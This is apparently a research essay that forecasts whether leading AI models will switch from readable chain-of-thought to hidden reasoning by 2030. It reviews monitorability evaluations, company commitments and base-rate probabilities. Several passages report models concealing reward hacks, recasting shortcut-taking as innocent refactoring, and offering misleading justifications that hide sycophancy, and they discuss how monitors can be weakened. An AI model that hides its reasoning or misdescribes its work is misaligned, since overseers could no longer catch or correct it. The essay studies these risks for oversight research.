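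*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by UK AISI, treats investigating incidents as a separate use from testing before release and monitoring during operation. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability for such incidents. Victims, courts and regulators would gain most from a readable record of the AI's reasoning. The company that chose the design may gain little, and the record could be used against it in court.

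### Hidden reasoning and copying by rivals

Developers also have a reason to want their models' reasoning hidden. Rivals can train a cheaper model to imitate a better one, and written reasoning is good training data for this. A model that reasons in hidden states produces no such text for them to use.

But companies with closed models already withhold the full reasoning, and rivals can copy the models anyway. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a small open model with 4 billion weights on the actions of a model with 27 billion, leaving the reasoning blank. The small model's success rate on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, rose from 7 to 18 percent. Adding short summaries of the larger model's reasoning raised it to 35 percent. Training on the visible outputs and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised it to 48 percent, and raised the small model's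 score on a test of fixing real software from 3 to 28 percent.

In the first experiment, the summaries contributed 17 of the 28 points gained. A company worried about copying therefore has a good reason to withhold summaries from customers, which could give it more protection and requires no new design. That worry is only a weak reason to stop the model from writing the text.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

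OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. In December 2025 it introduced 13 evaluations, run in 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
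- **Outcome property.** Researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case of cheating and be useless. The score therefore combines the share of real cases that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) with the share of innocent cases that it clears (the true negative rate):

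g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 90 percent of real cases and clears 80 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released the code for this score and most of the test data, so other developers can use the same measure.

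OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring its actions and final outputs in almost every setting. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the reasoning. Exceptions included a test called Scruples, in which monitors had great difficulty detecting from the reasoning that a model was trying to please the user.

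Monitors gain least from reading a model's reasoning when its actions are plainly harmful. For many severe kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise the most destructive actions without seeing any reasoning. The reasoning is most useful when an honest mistake would look the same as a deliberate one. If a model does poor work on safety research, for example, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back.

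OpenAI also estimated how much performance a company would have to give up for easier monitoring. It trained models with amounts of initial training compute that varied a hundredfold, and gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more computation, and the larger model would have performed slightly better with that same amount. OpenAI calls this loss of performance a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough because the company trained each model only once and did not count the time users would wait. OpenAI wrote that developers might eventually have to accept such a loss to release models safely.

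### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. A monitor given both reasoning and actions also did worse, while one given only actions did better.

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra sometimes wrote no reasoning and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When it wrote more, its scores mostly recovered. Two of the tests were exceptions. In one, on health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

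OpenAI and UK AISI also measured two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative. One is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Testers express this as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The other is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form and content of its reasoning, such as an instruction to use only lowercase letters. A model that follows such instructions well might also be able to choose what its reasoning reveals.

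| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning, competition mathematics (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1 percent | 60.9 percent |
| Controllability (UK AISI's test) | 48 percent | 93 percent |

UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the time horizon. However, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar horizon, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a broader set of tasks, although Astra came close to the top of the scale. Using data up to April 2026, the same team's median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra was about four years early.

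The rise in controllability also overturned a recent finding. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that none of 13 models scored above 15.4 percent for controllability. Reinforcement learning had cut the score more than tenfold in one small open model, but Astra's score rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, and quite confident that Astra's architecture does not explain the change.

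OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability, on the grounds that it stayed within safety and security restrictions better than Sol. The company evidently valued monitorability less than a new generation of model, which gives a rough upper limit on its worth to OpenAI. The limit is loose because OpenAI had not chosen the decline, and giving up readable reasoning altogether would be a much greater loss.

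### Losing legibility without changing the design

In the study that OpenAI published on 10 November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues examined what affects the same two abilities, which they treat as imperfect proxies for monitorability:

| What changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that makes the model better at predicting text | More reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes of architecture | More reasoning without a chain of thought |
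| Reinforcement learning | Can raise controllability |
| Training on data written by models | Can raise controllability |

They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Three of the four causes require no new architecture, and developers rely on all three to improve their models. A company could therefore lose much of the benefit of readable reasoning without deciding to give it up.

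Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests the same. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects results showing that models that predict text better consistently do more without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

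This matters for the forecast because it lowers the price of switching to hidden reasoning. The value of reading the reasoning is the difference between what a monitor catches with it and without it. From Sol to Astra that difference shrank from both sides, since monitors with full access did worse and monitors that saw only actions did better. In this invented example, two successive models each misbehave seriously 1,000 times a year, a missed case costs the developer $1 million, and it costs everyone together $5 million:

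| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught from actions alone | 700 | 750 |
| Cases caught from actions and reasoning | 950 | 900 |
| Extra cases caught by reading the reasoning | 250 | 150 |
| Worth to the developer | $250 million | $150 million |
| Worth to everyone | $1.25 billion | $750 million |

If hidden reasoning saved $200 million a year, the developer would keep text in the earlier model and drop it in the later one. For society as a whole, text would be worth keeping in both.

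The same trend also reduces the saving from a switch to hidden reasoning. Halving the cost of written reasoning saves 40 percent of the cost of an answer if reasoning makes up 80 percent of that cost, but only 25 percent if a better model writes less and reasoning makes up half. As monitorability declines, a switch would therefore sacrifice less but also save less, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

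### Reasoning in shorthand

Reasoning can also stay in text but become harder to read. UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally follow it, but it contains more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. Preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task, when a monitor would need it most.

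One example in the system card comes from Sol. The question was how fast particles must travel for two thirds of them to reach a detector, if one third do so at a given speed. Sol's calculation took up a single line:

20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2

A physicist could work out the missing steps, but most people could not. The example isn't typical, because Sol had been given an odd instruction about capital letters and apparently avoided words because of it. Word choice can also obscure what a model is doing. In coding tests that banned certain shortcuts, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the rule, while Astra often described doing the same thing as simply reorganising the code. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

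The cost of generating text encourages shorthand, and OpenAI notes that limits on length give models an incentive to reason less. Terse text might save about as much as hidden states do in current experiments, so a developer could get much of that saving without a new design. That makes a switch to hidden states less likely, but people would still lose the legibility they want from text. Automated monitors may be able to follow shorthand that people can't, but people would then have to trust the monitors' account of it.

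### What holds developers back

In 2025, researchers from several leading companies and elsewhere asked developers to measure monitorability, report it and consider it in design decisions. Since then, companies and outside groups have made promises and proposals, and the EU has introduced a reporting requirement. These measures differ in how they would address a competitor that adopted hidden reasoning.

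| Restraint | What it asks | Effect on a competitor that defects |
|---|---|---|
| The joint paper by Korbak and colleagues | Measure and report monitorability, and weigh it in design decisions | None, since it is advice |
| OpenAI's commitments | Don't train directly on the reasoning, publish controllability scores, stop monitoring from declining past a limit | None, since they cover only OpenAI |
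| Redwood Research's proposal | Disclose hidden depth as a multiple of an open model's | Would reveal the change if the competitor took part |
| Kokotajlo's call for an industry standard | Agree on technical specifications | None until companies sign one and someone enforces it |
| The EU's code of practice | Report to the AI Office | A signatory would have to report, but could still use the design |

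OpenAI's rule against training on the reasoning has a sound basis. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety document in which Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. The model left 11.2 percent of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout.

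OpenAI has nevertheless broken the rule by accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability in them and kept the rule. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. So outsiders can do some checking of a voluntary commitment, but in this case the company had to disclose the failure first.

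OpenAI's newest promise, and the one most relevant to the forecast, limits further decline in monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain point unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify that point. OpenAI also says it could maintain monitorability by other means, such as reading a model's internal activity. It could therefore keep the promise with a model that reasoned in hidden states, if those methods worked well enough.

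The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an outside check. Constantin reports that it makes the evaluation and reporting requested in the joint paper a required filing to the AI Office, which supervises such models in the EU. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign still have more generally worded duties under the EU's AI Act. Like the American rule on credit refusals, the code requires a company to give an account of its system but lets it choose an opaque one.

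No current rule or promise would stop a competitor from adopting hidden reasoning. Publicity has some effect, since Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a public assurance about Astra's depth within hours of a press report. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published a few days later, calls for international coordination. An agreement among the leading developers would most change what readable reasoning is worth to them.

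### Was readable reasoning ever reliable?

Some people conclude from the decline that developers should not have counted on readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) describes it as a piece of luck and lists four threats to it: drift away from legible English, direct pressure on the reasoning in training, indirect pressure, and a move to latent reasoning. The first three can destroy it without any change of architecture. If the time horizon without writing grew again by the same factor as it did from Sol to Astra, it would reach about four and a half hours, and another such step would take it to a full working week. On this view, a developer that gives up text loses something it was about to lose anyway.

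A single jump, which may be inflated, is a poor basis for that extrapolation. The readable reasoning that remains is also still useful. Korbak and colleagues point out that the most severe risks typically require advanced planning and reasoning, which are the tasks most likely to need a written chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. The chain of thought therefore still seems informative for work that is too long to do without writing.

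Some of the loss may also be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. It measures this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a reader thinks two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes one of them 90 percent likely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits of information. The method needs no monitor, so it avoids training the model against one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models they had not degraded. Nobody has shown that it works on a model like Astra, and a developer would have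 to pay for the extra training.

A developer's expectations matter here as much as the facts. If a company expects monitors to learn little from its next model's reasoning, it will count the benefit of readable reasoning for only a year or so when deciding whether to invest in a hidden design. It has a reason to keep its models reasoning in text if it thinks it can restore legibility.

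## Turning the cases and the evidence into a probability

The six historical cases can give a forecast a rough starting point that does not depend on how anyone feels about hidden reasoning.

| Argument | Winner | Reason | Timing | What decided the matter | What became of the loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1948: digital machines can outdo analog ones | Right | Right for long calculations | No date; 25 years for simulation | Cheaper and faster digital parts | A research niche |
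| Patterson and Ditzel, 1980: RISC will beat CISC | Right for workstations and phones, wrong for PCs | Right about speed | About right for workstations | In PCs, existing software and Intel's translation hardware | x86 survived as an interface |
| Shazeer and colleagues, 2017: sparse networks will beat dense ones | Right | Right | No date; seven or eight years | Real savings on existing chips | Dense blocks survive as the experts |
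| Most programmers, about 1954: compilers can't match hand-written code | Wrong | True of earlier systems | Overtaken within four years | Compiled programs ran almost as fast | Compilers now write the machine code |
| Sutton, 2019: general methods will beat built-in knowledge | Right for chess evaluation | Mostly right | No date; a year and a half | A lead of about 90 Elo points | Deleted from Stockfish, kept in ShashChess |
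| Rudin, 2019: readable models can match black boxes | Mixed | Right for several sets of data | Not applicable | A duty to give reasons, and small gaps in accuracy | Lenders use both kinds |

### A base rate from six cases

To get a rate from these cases, a forecaster has to ask the same question of each, such as whether the design that promised more performance from the machine took over the job. Three of the six did, namely digital computers, sparse networks and the chess network. Of the others, RISC did not take over PCs, hand-written machine code lost to Fortran, and opaque models have only partly replaced scorecards in lending.

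The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a count into a probability for the next case:

probability = (takeovers + 1) / (cases + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming, before looking at the cases, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. They stop a forecaster from concluding that something is certain because it happened three times out of three. Here the rule gives 4/8, or 50 percent. On the same assumption, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate lies between 23 and 77 percent. With only the three contests between computing designs, the estimate is 60 percent and the 90 percent range is 25 to 90 percent.

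Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the cases as independent and the coding as beyond dispute. Small changes in the coding shift the estimate considerably:

| Change | Takeovers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 50 percent |
| Judge RISC by workstations and phones | 4 of 6 | 63 percent |
| Count digital simulation as a failure, since analog was faster for decades | 2 of 6 | 38 percent |
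| Leave out chess | 2 of 5 | 43 percent |
| Add Itanium and pruning as failures | 3 of 8 | 40 percent |

So history supports a starting probability of roughly 40 to 60 percent that a more efficient design eventually takes over, but we can't use it to narrow that range.

### How closely the cases resemble this one

Hidden states cut the cost of answers by at most about half, and past designs with gains of roughly that size have both won and lost. The MIPS machine outperformed a comparable VAX by more than a factor of two, but RISC still failed to displace x86 in PCs. The Switch Transformer's speed-up was similar, at 2.5-fold, and sparse networks won.

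The effort of switching is harder to match to a past case. An AI developer controls its own models, as Apple controlled its Macs, and doesn't need customers to rewrite anything. But the training methods for hidden reasoning remain unproven at scale, which is closer to Itanium's position before its compilers existed.

Credit scoring is the closest match to AI in terms of who opacity harms, because refused applicants, like the public, don't choose the design. Chess is a poor match on this point, because an unexplained move endangers nobody. But Stockfish's output looked the same after its design changed, just as a language model that reasoned in hidden states would still answer in text. The x86 chips also kept their interface while the interior changed, but they translated instructions exactly, and a chain of thought need not be an exact translation of the model's internal reasoning.

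The analog case is the weakest match because its users trusted the computer, wanted to understand the missile or factory they were studying with it, and replaced their machines over decades. Compilers are also a weak match, because the readable program came first and the compiler produced the machine code from it.

A forecaster could weight the cases accordingly, for example by giving sparse networks and chess full weight, RISC, compilers and credit scoring half, and analog computers a quarter. That makes 2.25 takeovers in 3.75 cases, for which the rule gives 3.25/5.75, or 57 percent. The weights are as open to dispute as the coding and change the probability little, so the calculation below uses the unweighted count.

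### Starting probabilities for three outcomes

The question is about the most capable public model at the end of 2030. Estimating the probability for the end of 2028 and the end of 2031 shows how much it depends on the date, and the probability for 2030 lies between those two estimates.

With three possible outcomes, the rule adds 1 to each outcome's count and 3 to the total. The three takeovers correspond to long reasoning becoming mainly hidden. PCs and credit scoring ended in mixtures, which correspond to readable text with at least ten times today's hidden depth. Fortran corresponds to readable text with hidden depth near today's.

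| Outcome | Cases | Eventual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning mainly hidden | 3 | 4/9 = 44 percent |
| Text, with ten times the depth or more | 2 | 3/9 = 33 percent |
| Text, with depth near today's | 1 | 2/9 = 22 percent |

The probability of a takeover has dropped from 50 to 44 percent only because there are now three categories. This sensitivity to the number of categories is a known weakness of the rule.

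These are probabilities that a change happens eventually. Coconut appeared in late 2024, so the two forecast dates, the end of 2028 and the end of 2031, fall about four and seven years later. Of the three past takeovers, Stockfish's took three years from its first network, sparse networks took seven or eight, and digital simulation took about 25. One of the three was complete within four years, and two within seven if we include sparse networks, which are borderline. The rule of succession turns these counts into 40 and 60 percent. Multiplying the eventual probabilities by these figures gives hidden reasoning an 18 percent chance by the end of 2028 (44 × 0.4) and 27 percent by the end of 2031. The middle outcome starts at 13 and 20 percent, and the rest goes to text near today's depth.

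### Adjusting for the evidence

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an outcome, relative to text near today's depth, by some factor. A factor of 0.5 halves those odds. All the factors are illustrative judgements, and readers can replace them with their own.

| | 2028: text | 2028: deeper text | 2028: hidden | 2031: text | 2031: deeper text | 2031: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 69% | 13% | 18% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
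| Gains and training so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Astra's reported looping | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of readable reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Faster research, more reinforcement learning | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Result** | **83%** | **13%** | **4%** | **58%** | **26%** | **16%** |

For hidden reasoning in 2031, the product is 27 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.9 × 2, or about 14.6. The products for the other two outcomes are 53 and 24.3. Dividing each of the three by their total, 91.9, gives the last row. Linear interpolation between the two dates gives about 66 percent for text, 22 percent for deeper text and 12 percent for hidden reasoning at the end of 2030.

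**Gains and training so far.** Hidden reasoning has shown only small gains in experiments, has not been demonstrated at large scale, and is not confirmed to be used in any leading model. All three facts count against it, but they are largely the same evidence. If the gains were large, someone would probably have scaled it up, and a leading model might already use it. Giving each fact its own factor of 0.3 would multiply the odds by 0.027, so they share one factor. That factor lowers the odds less for 2031, because today's methods are weaker evidence about models five years away.

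Deeper text also gets a lower probability, because the best number of loops has been small when total compute is held equal. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds that training time also limits depth. Companies rarely let a training run exceed six months, and a deeper model takes longer to process each batch of text, so it gets through fewer batches in that time. Larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

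If a leading company already loops its layers, as reported for Astra, it can add more loops later and its competitors may copy it. This raises the probability of only the middle outcome, because looping alone is unlikely to replace a long chain of thought.

**Value of readable reasoning.** The factors are close to 1 because no rule binds every developer and much of the benefit goes to outsiders. They could be even closer to 1 by 2031 if monitoring keeps getting less informative. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an OpenAI job advertisement that mentions "preparing for potential losses of Chain-of-Thought monitorability".

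**Faster research.** AI systems that do more of the research could solve the training problems sooner than people solved those of sparse networks. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* offers a simple way to estimate when this could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at leading companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2. The part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and at an uplift of 20 a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. To reach 20, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, or 21 months from mid-2026.

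That would be the spring of 2028, too late to have much effect on the best model at the end of that year, but early enough to matter by 2031. The estimate assumes progress is as fast as technically feasible. Faster research could also improve written reasoning, which is why the factor for 2031 is only 2.

### What moves the answer most

Doubling any one factor has the same effect as doubling another, so it is more useful to compare the range of values a reasonable person might choose for each. The next table starts from unrounded values and changes one input at a time, holding the rest fixed.

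| Input | Range | Hidden reasoning at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and training so far | 0.1 to 1 | 6 to 38 percent |
| Faster research | 1 to 4 | 8 to 27 percent |
| Share of takeovers complete within seven years | 40 to 80 percent | 10 to 21 percent |
| Value of readable reasoning | 0.4 to 1.2 | 8 to 20 percent |
| Historical coding | One takeover recoded as a mixture, or x86 as a takeover | 11 to 21 percent |

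The forecast depends far more on the size of the gain than on how the past cases are coded. Someone who thinks the current experiments are uninformative about large models, and so sets that factor to 1, should give hidden reasoning by 2031 more than twice the probability calculated here. Several inputs could also be wrong in the same direction, because fast research would probably also increase the gain. A range of 5 to 40 percent for 2031 seems fair.

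### What the AI 2027 scenario predicted

The best-known dated prediction is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional leading company adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its newest model in March 2027. *AI 2027* guessed that real companies had not done this because the gain in performance was small compared with the loss of parallel training. It forecast that the tradeoff would look much better by April 2027, because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would happen after the initial stage.

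The fictional company keeps that model in-house, so a public release would come later. The writers also named substitutes that would serve the same purpose in the story, such as artificial languages that people can't easily read, or chains of thought trained to look harmless. They acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make their story considerably more optimistic.

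March 2027 was not a central estimate for this detail. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team tried to get the most important points right and then had to fill in many specifics that were individually unlikely. The team saw 2027 as close to the most likely year for full automation, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder at publication was 2030.

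The group has since moved its general timelines in both directions. In July 2025 it moved its median for superhuman coding a year and a half later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then brought Kokotajlo's median for a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of 2026 the group judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At that speed, the scenario's 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would take longer, and the neuralese breakthrough would come between about June 2027 and January 2028. This calculation only rescales the scenario's dates, and general progress in AI could stay on schedule while text remained the better medium.

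A 4 percent chance of mainly hidden reasoning by the end of 2028 is therefore much lower than the scenario implies. Most of the difference comes from evidence that appeared after the scenario, especially the experiments in which nearly all the useful content of hidden thoughts could have fitted into tokens.

### Prediction markets

On Manifold, a website where people trade on forecasts with play money, traders have generally given hidden reasoning better odds than this calculation does.

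| Question | Market price | Nearest figure from the worked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least one top reasoning model use neuralese by January 2029? | 66 percent (December 2025) | 17 percent for deeper text or hidden reasoning |
| Will a top model think in a form people can't follow by the end of 2030? | 70 percent (February 2026) | 34 percent for the same two outcomes |
| Will the first AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold mainly use text? | 47 percent (December 2025) | 88 percent against mainly hidden reasoning at the end of 2030 |

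The first price comes from Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* Its terms are much easier to meet, because any of the three to five best models qualifies, including one that a company uses only internally, and a hidden channel alongside ordinary text is enough. Only seven people had traded on it.

Traders also put 38 percent on neuralese by January 2027. If no model qualifies by then, the same prices imply a probability of (66 − 38)/(100 − 38), or 45 percent, that one will in the following two years. People could dispute whether a model has qualified, because a design counts under the rules if a hidden state can go through part of the network an arbitrary number of times, and outsiders don't know whether Astra's loops are adjustable.

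Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* is worded even more loosely. Its creator would probably count text that became unintelligible during training. The market price was 86 percent in November 2025 and 70 percent three months later. The wording could explain most of the gap between the market and the worked forecast. If the chance of much deeper hidden computation were 34 percent and, independently, the chance that some leading model's text became unreadable were 50 percent, the total would be 1 − 0.66 × 0.5, or 67 percent.

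The third question in the table is Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* on Manifold. Its price fell from 56 percent in May to 47 percent in December 2025, the same figure that *13 Arguments* cited that year. The market had only ten traders, so a dozen or so small trades could account for the whole decline. It doesn't close until 2100, and "yes" also requires long thoughts, so a readable model that thinks too briefly could resolve it to "no". The 53 percent for "no" therefore can't be used as an estimate of the chance of hidden reasoning alone.

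These markets are thinly traded and mostly predate the 2026 experiments, so they are poor grounds for replacing the worked figures. They still give some reason to take the upper half of the 5 to 40 percent range seriously.

### Markets on the transformer

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, asked a broader question on Manifold, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* It would resolve "no" only if a leading design was at least as different from transformers as transformers are from recurrent networks. According to Manifold, the probability of "yes" was 68 percent in December 2024. It had risen to 91 percent when *13 Arguments* cited the market, and was 97 percent in mid-December 2025, about three weeks before the market closed.

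On those terms the answer was yes. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found no other kind of model among the ten best on any major benchmark. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had been more confident in October 2024, when 61 of them gave a probability of 85 percent on a similar question from Barnett, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*.

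This is a modest success for people who bet on the incumbent. But a looped transformer is still a transformer, and one that feeds back its hidden state may be too, so a forecaster could be right about Gao's question and wrong about hidden reasoning.

Two later questions show how far forecasts of nearly the same event can differ. In October 2025, 19 forecasters on a 2024 Metaculus question gave transformers a 98 percent chance of still leading on most language tests on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which follows a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush about the same day, stood at 64 percent in April 2026 with 129 traders. A 34-point gap on an event less than a year away is a reason not to read much into any single forecast.

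### Where named researchers stand

Hashim recounts that Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt were among the researchers most alarmed by the reports about Astra. Raschka, by contrast, regards looping as a minor change, and *13 Arguments* was slightly more optimistic than either Roger's or Gao's market that companies would stick with transformers.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki doesn't fit this division, because he expects monitoring to weaken even if the design hardly changes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* goes further and gives a "very high" chance that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will no longer do the job companies now give it. Someone can accept that prediction and still give hidden reasoning a low probability, because the worked forecast is about which design prevails and would still count text as text even if monitors couldn't use it.

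### Observations that should change the forecast

The thresholds below are judgements too, but setting them in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The revised figures come from changing the relevant factors in the calculation for the end of 2031.

| Observation | Direction | Revised estimate for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations halves its total cost by reasoning in hidden states, at equal accuracy | Towards hidden reasoning | Hidden: 16 to 38 percent |
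| A test at the same scale finds a saving below 10 percent | Away from hidden reasoning | Hidden: 16 to 6 percent |
| A leading developer discloses that hidden depth has tripled in one generation | Towards deeper text | Deeper text: 26 to 42 percent |
| A leading developer discloses ten times the depth of today's models | The middle outcome, at least, has arrived for that model | Text near today's depth needs a reversal |
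| A binding rule makes every leading developer disclose hidden depth | Towards text | Hidden: 16 to 13 percent |
| A binding rule or agreement limits hidden depth for all of them | Strongly towards text | Hidden: 16 to 9 percent |

The first observation would matter most, but a company might keep it secret, so a disclosed rise in depth could be the first public sign. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies disclose depth and also say when they train a model on the output of a deeper one. Without the second disclosure, a company could keep a hidden reasoner in-house and release a shallow public model that had learned from it. The forecast would then resolve as text, even though much of the reasoning behind the public model's abilities was hidden.

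The middle outcome would become much more likely if the best number of loops at equal computation rose above ten in models with at least 100 billion weights, and less likely if that number stayed between two and five at that size. A leading model that carried unreadable memories from one conversation to the next would also count towards the middle outcome, even if it used no loops.

Models can become able to do longer tasks without writing anything down just by getting better at predicting text, so growth in this ability does not reliably indicate a change of design. OpenAI has published the relationship between the two skills for its own models, and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same. With those figures, a forecaster could look for a model that does tasks twice as long as its skill at prediction would suggest. Finding one would be a reason to suspect a deeper design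 and to raise the probability of the middle outcome before any company confirmed such a design.
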